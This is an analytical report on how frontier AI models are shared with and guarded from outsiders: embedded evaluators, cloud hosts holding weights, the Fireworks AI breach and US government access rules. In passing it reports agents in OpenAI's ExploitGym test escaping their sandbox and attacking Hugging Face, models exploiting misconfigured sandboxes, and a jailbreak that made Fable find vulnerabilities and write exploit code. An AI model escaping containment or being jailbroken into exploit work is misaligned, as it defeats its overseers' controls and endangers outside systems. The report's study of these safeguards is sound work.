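On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what they cover.

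Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Starting new testers with little access makes sense, but it also gives those who hope to move to a higher tier a reason to soften their criticism.

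OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. It offers them some of the resources its own researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each has its own task:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
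- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. A second, broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, with a longer follow-on planned for early 2027.
- Goodfire will study the activity inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

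Apollo's terms are the most fully described. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may disclose a refusal to confirm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

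| Arrangement (2026) | Outsiders | Main limits on access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI, July–August | 2 | Escorts; company devices kept on site | Broad summary only; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, July–August | 3 | Dates chosen by OpenAI | OpenAI could redact; METR could state whether this affected its conclusions |
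| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | 6 | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture | No veto; METR can publicly challenge redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November | 6 | Agreed claims, models and periods; approved employees | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain the effect on its conclusions |

### "Employee-like" access

Critics compare OpenAI's programme with a pledge its chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an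 employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators on the Hugging Face attack and is one of three safety employees the company has since dismissed. He thinks OpenAI is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

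OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, describes the access as deep and aimed at the most important safety claims.

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, because an employee can ask a colleague a question without first getting the colleague approved. OpenAI has some security reason to withhold Slack, since chat logs contain secrets from every part of a company, a concern Mercor's customers have reason to share. But an assessor who reads Slack on a guarded company laptop creates much less risk than a supplier that stores it. The restriction on conversations is harder to defend, because it does little to stop theft by an assessor who already has source code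 and makes a worried employee much less likely to speak up.

### Redactions

Developers worry that assessors will carry trade secrets to rivals. A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes two precautions under discussion in October. Laboratory staff could observe the assessors at work, and an assessor embedded at one laboratory would be barred from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable for METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR limits information about a non-public model to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it only by a codename (METR, 2026). This guards against gossip and stolen files, but no policy can stop researchers from remembering a good idea when they change jobs.

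The same fear leads developers to control publication. Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to two people Reuters interviewed. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

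Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a study published on 5 November, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top. METR had examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The work began before the embedding programme and is separate from it, but it came with similar access and redaction rights.

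Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, making the risks worse. That argument is plausible for this subject, but it would justify hiding almost any evidence that AI research is speeding up. The public has to trust METR's judgement, and knows this only because METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions.

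METR has used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier METR review, of Anthropic's February report, was more critical of the evidence, although METR was not embedded and worked from documents Anthropic had shared. METR found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and that the evidence did not support the report's conclusion, though METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds. A good reviewer can find a weak argument from outside, but embedding is more useful when the company has not written the argument down or has not included the relevant evidence in the documents it sends.

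### Money and numbers

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. But it pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR's refusal of payment better protects its independence, but few organisations could afford to do the same.

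Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that access itself gives laboratories leverage over what evaluators report. This applies equally to METR and Accenture, because a developer can decline to invite either back.

Six people is also a very small team. Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the resident examiners that regulators place in banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, while six people at a frontier laboratory will spend most of their time keeping up. Adding examiners would help, but it would also increase the number of insiders.

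### Inside or outside?

Placing testers inside the laboratory is the safer way to share secrets with them. An assessor using company hardware can still memorise or photograph something, but six more people add little to the risk already posed by employees with the same access. Sharing with an outside tester adds that organisation's servers, keys and staff to what an attacker could target.

It is less clear that running a dangerous test inside the laboratory makes it safer. OpenAI was running ExploitGym in its own environment when the agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face. In August, Anthropic reviewed its internal tests and found that models had taken advantage of several misconfigured sandboxes, although no outside systems were harmed. Anthropic now rightly applies the August practices to itself as well as to its partners.

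Outside testing is also harder for a developer to influence. A company that hosts every test can see the questions and might train on them, even by accident. It can also narrow the scope of a test or investigation, as OpenAI did by limiting the dates covered by the Hugging Face investigation. Outside testers should therefore still run some of the hacking tests done with the safeguards off, but with fewer testers and in sealed sandboxes. Embedded assessors can better check the developer's claims about training, monitoring and incidents, provided they can tell the public when a redaction has removed something important.

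In both settings, someone other than the sandbox's operator should also check it. Before a test begins, Anthropic could try to load a website from Irregular's machines, and METR's staff could do the same at Anthropic.

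## Cloud and inference providers that hold model weights

Most AI developers rent their computers, so even a developer that keeps testers on its own premises usually has to trust outsiders with its weights. Claude and ChatGPT run largely in data centres owned by other companies.

Laboratories rent computers mainly because a large data centre takes years to build and needs chips, land and electricity that the big cloud companies already have. Even a laboratory with enough computers gains by placing its model with several hosts, because a customer such as a bank that keeps its records with Amazon would usually rather use Claude there than send the records elsewhere.

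### The main hosts

In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's AI chips. In November it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and said Amazon remained its primary cloud provider and training partner. It has since added SpaceX as a supplier. For years Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud host. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The following week OpenAI announced a $38 billion agreement with Amazon.

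Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop their own AI models, so Anthropic's hosts are also its competitors. They have strong reasons to behave well, since they earn money when Claude runs on their machines, and a cloud company caught stealing from one customer would frighten its other customers.

Unreleased models are probably stored in fewer places than public ones, because a developer has no reason to copy a model to every region before customers can use it. But a restricted model can still be on several companies' machines. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it offered partners Mythos Preview through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through its own API.

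### Where the weights are, and who could reach them

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has one terabyte of weights, which fits on a single disk. To run the model, a server fetches the weights over the network, loads them into its main memory and passes them to its accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. A model this large has to be split across several accelerators, and it stays in their memory while it is in service.

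| Where the weights are | Their usual state | Who at the host might read them |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Administrators, if they can also get the key |
| Network | Encrypted | Nobody without the key |
| Server's main memory | Readable | Whoever controls the virtualisation layer or can tamper with the machine |
| Accelerator's memory | Readable | The same people, though tampering is harder |

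The virtualisation layer, the software that divides a physical machine among customers, controls each customer's memory. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls this layer can therefore read what the customer is running. Cloud companies restrict their own staff's access. Amazon, for example, says that its system gives employees no way to log in to the machines that run customers' servers. Customers can't easily check this from outside.

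Technicians handle the hardware when they replace disks and memory, and someone with time alone at a machine could attach a device to it. The host's suppliers matter too, because they write the firmware that starts each machine, make the chips and sometimes own the building.

Limits on outgoing traffic are a useful defence against most thieves, because weights are large. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so:

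at 10 gigabits per second, copying takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

at 10 megabits per second, copying takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Copying the weights out would then take days, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit only works on connections that the company controls, and an employee of the hosting provider could still carry out a disk containing the weights.

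### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption at rest scrambles stored files, so someone who steals a disk can't read it without the key. The protection therefore depends on who holds the key. If the host's key service holds it, an administrator with enough permissions, or an intruder using that administrator's login, may be able to decrypt the files. If the laboratory holds it, the host can't read the files in storage. But accelerators can't compute with encrypted weights at a useful speed, so the server has to decrypt them before the model can run.

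Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights at that point. The processor sets aside part of its memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip, so the virtualisation layer cannot read the contents. When a program starts in the protected area, the processor takes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with another key built in by the manufacturer, a step called attestation. The laboratory's key server checks the signature and the fingerprint before it sends the key that decrypts the weights. If an administrator at the host has altered the software, the fingerprint will not match and the server will not send the key.

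Accelerators got this protection later than ordinary processors. Nvidia introduced it with its H100 chip, which encrypts data travelling between the processor and the accelerator. The weights are still unencrypted in the H100's own memory. Nvidia relies on this memory being very hard to probe because it is sealed into the same package as the chip.

Physical access remains a weakness. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. For under $1,000 they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. They used it to extract attestation keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors, then used those keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's accelerators. An attacker with such a key can forge the signed fingerprint, and the laboratory's key server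 may then send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope for the technology, but a host's technicians are best placed to carry them out.

Attestation lets a customer trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. When Amazon or Google hosts a model on chips it designed itself, the manufacturer and the host are the same company, so the customer has to trust that company either way.

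Confidential computing is still worth having. It would stop a curious administrator or an intruder who has taken over the virtualisation layer, both much more common threats than a technician who physically tampers with the hardware. It does not protect against a stolen API key, because the system will answer any request that appears to come from a paying customer.

### RAND's five security levels

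*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, sets out a scale for protecting weights. Dan Lahav of Irregular co-wrote it. Each level describes the attackers a laboratory should be able to withstand, with a rough team size and budget as an illustration.

| Level | Attacks it should withstand | RAND's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
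| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading state-level hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same hackers' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Google DeepMind's safety framework still uses the scale to recommend stronger protection for more dangerous models.

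Public ratings of the laboratories' security are mostly outsiders' estimates. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, placed its fictional leading laboratory at level 2 in early 2026 and still working towards level 3. Anthropic's stated aims in 2025, which it may not have met, were close to level 3 because they covered organised cybercrime. But they left out the insiders with the most access, whom level 3 is supposed to cover.

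Any such rating is too generous, for two reasons. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so they are only as secure as the weakest host that holds them. RAND also set its attacker budgets before AI models were good at hacking, and a criminal with a model like Mythos Preview could do much more with $10,000 than RAND assumed.

### Did Anthropic promise to resist its own hosts?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking the security commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. For models at a capability level called ASL-3, Anthropic had promised strong protection against most attackers who might try to steal the weights, including "corporate espionage teams".

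Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold Claude's weights in many of their data centres. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Staff could alter access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different server, and a competent team could then extract the weights "without too much difficulty". Anthropic had published a paper on confidential computing with Irregular that year, but most of its recommendations were not yet standard practice in data centres.

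Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said instead that the attack was outside the policy's scope. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders with access to systems that process weights, and Karnofsky thought that people at a cloud host could be insiders too.

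Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counted as an "insider". Habryka had asked between five and 15 people, and none of them thought the word included a host's staff. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, whereas most readers would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky said he had meant people with authorised access to the weights, and he doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had it.

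That explanation weakens his defence. A data-centre executive who can reach the machines but has no permission to see the weights is not an insider in Karnofsky's narrower sense, so the exclusion doesn't apply. A theft on that executive's orders is corporate espionage, which Anthropic had promised to resist. Karnofsky's remaining argument was that such people would probably struggle to get the weights out, though he was not confident of this.

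Habryka has the better reading of the policy, because a promise to resist corporate spies means little if it leaves out the companies best placed to steal the weights. He did not establish that Anthropic broke the promise, because that depends on whether a host's team could extract the weights. Nobody has publicly shown that one could do so from Anthropic's systems, and Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships. TEE.fail makes Habryka's claim more plausible, but the researchers attacked machines they controlled, not a guarded data centre with a customer watching for anomalies.

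Karnofsky is more convincing about the danger. Anthropic's main worry at ASL-3 was that terrorists might get help from a model, and a theft by Amazon would hardly make that more likely. Habryka himself estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he compared the scandal that would follow to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Karnofsky accepted that the threat could become important with more capable models, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than five months later.

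Anthropic has since replaced the policy. The old version required it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, and its security plans are now part of a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that Anthropic now has to make a good argument for its decisions but also decides what counts as one. A critic who found a gap like Habryka's today would have a weaker commitment to hold the company to.

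### The breach at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI is an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. It specialises in open-weight models, which anyone may download, and helps customers train them further on their own data. It has more than 10,000 customers, and investors valued it at $17.5 billion in July, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Besides these public models, Fireworks holds customers' data, the models they have customised and credentials for systems elsewhere.

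On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. The intruder had read environment variables, the settings that a program loads when it starts, from evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts. Customers had stored API keys and other secrets in these variables. Fireworks' first notice reported no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or inference traffic. On 9 November, the company revised this to say that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights for some accounts, according to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the company's notices.

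In a second intrusion, on 24 October, the attacker reached Fireworks' research machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them, which had its own security incident on 23 October. Fireworks' customers were relying on this provider too, though most had probably never examined it. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November notice.

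Fireworks blames the early October intrusion on a criminal group that wanted to make money. It has not said who was behind the second intrusion or explained how its internal credentials leaked.

### How the breach reached Uber, Cursor and Notion

Uber had built a cloud storage environment for Fireworks to work in. On 7 October the attackers used Fireworks' credentials to copy names, addresses, dates of birth and images of driver's licences from it. Uber notified 149,346 people, according to UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*. According to Uber's legal filing, quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, Uber's security team monitored the environment and had set up alerts, but none went off because the attackers used valid credentials and moved the data along permitted routes.

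Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials a day before the attackers took Uber's data and told Uber two days after. A warning on the 6th might have prevented the theft, since Uber could have cut the connection at once. Investigators rarely know on the first day which customers are at risk, so Fireworks may have been trying to find out. A host in that position should warn every customer that has given it credentials, even if some warnings prove to be false alarms.

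The attack on Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX owns, took more steps. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket of coding agent traces, records of what its AI did for users, which were used to train models. The key could only read data. But a few traces contained passwords and keys that Cursor had failed to remove, and the attacker used those to get into Cursor's business software, then into archived source code and customer support records, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*.

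On 29 October the attacker used another stolen credential to put a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, the extension tried to give the attacker remote access to the user's computer, but a key step needed administrator rights and would have failed on most machines. Anthropic had done nothing wrong and had no part in the storage arrangement, but the malware was distributed under its product's name.

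Cursor had followed the usual advice by giving its supplier a read-only key, but such a key limits the damage only if the data it can read contains no other keys. Cursor has since started scanning more of its internal data for secrets and has limited where many of its suppliers' credentials can be used. Those limits would stop a thief working from an ordinary computer, but not one who sends requests from inside the supplier's own systems, as Uber's filing suggests the attackers in its case may have done.

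Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open models and to sort users' AI chats into categories for its Insights feature. Arghire reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) that the attackers obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion customers' workspaces, and that most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular account. Some may still contain passwords that users typed into the chat.

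Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion. Notion's developers initially believed that only synthetic test data was affected. They still disconnected from Fireworks the next morning and deleted their files there, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records were affected. Deleting the files was sensible, but the attackers had probably already copied them.

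Fireworks says it has no evidence of exposed prompts or answers, but that statement concerns its live inference service, which doesn't keep prompts or answers by default. Transcripts that a customer hands over for sorting are stored, and a promise not to retain live traffic doesn't cover them. The statement therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with Notion's loss.

All three companies trace their losses to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused them all.

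### Whose weights were they?

No lab has reported losing an unreleased model through Fireworks, but such a loss can't be ruled out because Fireworks has not named the customers whose weights the attackers reached.

"Incomplete model weights" could mean that the attackers copied only part of a finished model's files. Part of a model is usually useless alone, but many Fireworks customers start from an open model, so a thief could try to fill the gaps with the public version. The phrase could also mean that the weights came from models still in training, which is how 杨 reads it. In that case an unreleased model leaked, though its owner could be any company that customises open models.

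Cursor is the most likely link to a frontier developer, because its owner, SpaceX, also makes the Grok models and because Cursor used Fireworks for both training and inference. Cursor says the attack did not affect Grok Bot or SpaceX's other AI products, but it does not mention model weights. Public evidence indicates that the attackers stole data and credentials. They may also have stolen weights, but nobody has explained that possible theft.

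A criminal group reached model weights at Fireworks, a company founded in 2022. A host at level 3 on RAND's scale should withstand a cybercrime syndicate, so the incident gives a rough idea of where some smaller hosts stand. It is weak evidence about Amazon or Google, which have far larger security teams. A frontier developer that turns to younger hosts for more computers should assume they are at level 2 until they prove otherwise.

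### Stolen keys for resale

Fireworks says the attackers wanted to sell access to AI models, a business known as LLMjacking, so they were probably not looking for weights. In LLMjacking, a thief steals a company's API key and resells the use of it, and the company gets the bill. Google's security researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

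Fireworks was one of many targets. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that had reported security incidents between October and early November. Several attacks targeted environment variables, as at Fireworks, but Wiz found no shared flaw and too little evidence to blame one group. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing because of its incident, so Mercor's growth after its own breach may not be typical of smaller suppliers.

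Wiz followed two of the stolen keys. Somebody tested each one within 30 minutes of its theft. For the next few days, somebody made between 14 and 120 requests a day with the first key, probably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, the thieves used it to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and about 90% succeeded. The second key had restrictions on it. After seven days it appeared in what looked like a resale operation, which made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours.

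If 90% of 800,000 requests succeeded over 30 hours, the thieves received about 24,000 answers an hour, enough to pass Anthropic's distillation threshold of about 10,000 transcripts in about 25 minutes. Wiz's account does not identify the models they used, and customers who resell access want many unrelated answers, not a training set. But a competitor could buy from the same resellers, and a laboratory whose model is available through a cloud host would see only a sudden rise in one cloud customer's traffic.

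Both victims had several days to replace the key after it was tested and before it was used heavily. A host that warns its customers on the day it finds an intruder can therefore prevent most of the cost, if they act on the warning.

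## Government access before release

Governments, like other outside evaluators, get unreleased models to test. In 2026 the US government also began to influence which other outsiders could have a model, and when. A developer that wants to share an unreleased model with a bank in Canada or a testing institute in London now has to consider what the US government will allow.

### Who tests for the US and UK governments

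CAISI, the American testing centre, has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it announced that it had renegotiated both agreements and signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Specialists from other agencies can join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. People in several departments may therefore use a model that a laboratory shares with one small office.

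The centre has little money and unstable leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published in Spanish by América TeVé. One director, Collin Burns, lasted four days, reportedly because White House officials were concerned about ties to Anthropic, a former employer. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is filling in. The government has since renamed the centre CAISSI, with "superintelligence" in the title. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular models.

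Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, also tests models before release by agreement with their developers. Neither body can require developers to provide a model, but the European Commission has had legal power to evaluate general-purpose models since August.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for sharing the most capable models with the government. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. The NSA director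 decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

A participating developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release "to other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's first release to partners, though news reports often describe them as running up to the public release. The government would therefore get a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to partners, before any early-access customer did. Data contractors and cloud hosts would still have the model sooner, because developers need them to build it. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access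 to frontier models*.

One clause of the order makes the government's access to models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These are the right subjects, and insider risk is an obvious one after a government staffer exposed access to dozens of xAI's models in 2025. But the order sets no standard for any of them. It does not specify whether agencies get an API key or the weights, how many agencies may use a model, or when their access must end. It also includes the usual clause that nobody can enforce it in court against the government, so a developer whose model leaked from an agency would need a contract or another law to get compensation.

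Another part of the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. They badly need help finding flaws in their software, but few have the staff to guard a powerful model. The order therefore encourages sharing with more partners and gives the government a part in choosing them.

### What is known about the framework

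The White House finished the framework by its deadline, according to an official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration planned to give the details only to participating companies.

Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, requested the documents, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused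 despite an agreement it had reached with the nonprofit in September.

The government had to provide an index of the documents it was withholding. The index lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Officials cited three exemptions for withholding it, which protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents.

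Officials told AI companies that the government would review only "closed" models, such as those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to unnamed sources cited in giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. That reduces the government's work but excludes open-weight models, for which early testing matters most because a developer can't recall weights once it has published them. In July, unnamed sources told CNBC that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their lists of partners, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said participation was voluntary.

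Secrecy makes sense for the hacking test, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, but less sense for the rules on protecting models. Anthropic published its conditions for outside testers in August, and an attacker gains little from reading that API keys must stay outside the sandbox. Seven pages also leave little room for detailed security requirements, though these may be in separate agreements with each company.

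### Amazon's report and the June export order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their 5.1 successors, they were one model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, while Mythos went only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, probably from Amazon itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press accounts that an American company had taken such concerns to senior officials.

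At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An is-informed letter is a private notice that a company needs an export licence for a particular product or customer. The Commerce Department often uses them to stop sales of chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers. This one required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

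Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Customers using it through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds waited a little longer, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

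Amazon was Anthropic's host, reseller, Glasswing partner and competitor. Nothing suggests that Amazon reported the flaw to hurt a competitor, and it lost sales of Fable while the model was offline. It also helped Anthropic review the problem afterwards. But the episode shows that a partner's report to the government can take a developer's best product off the market within days, and a less scrupulous partner might exaggerate a flaw.

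### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Reuters, as cited by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had not cooperated when officials asked the company to fix the bypass, and that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Amodei argued in three phone calls with officials that the bypass did not work against the model's safeguards in general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

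In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence and that the flaws were minor and already known. It later tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in law. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything.

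The published evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Amazon's technique gave attackers very little. The government has not published its own evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials knew of something worse. Their caution was also easier to understand than Anthropic implied. The model had been public for three days, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. An official who heard of one bypass so soon after release could reasonably worry that others would soon follow.

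A ban on foreign nationals did not fit that worry. American criminals can use a jailbreak just as easily as foreign spies, and a foreign intelligence service can use an American's account. The ban would have stopped honest users abroad but hindered a determined spy much less. The actual fix was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often.

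Lawyers had other objections. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* called the order's breadth unprecedented and said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a connection with the Pentagon's dispute with the company. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software over a network, without receiving the software itself, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would hardly be necessary if the department already had that power. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

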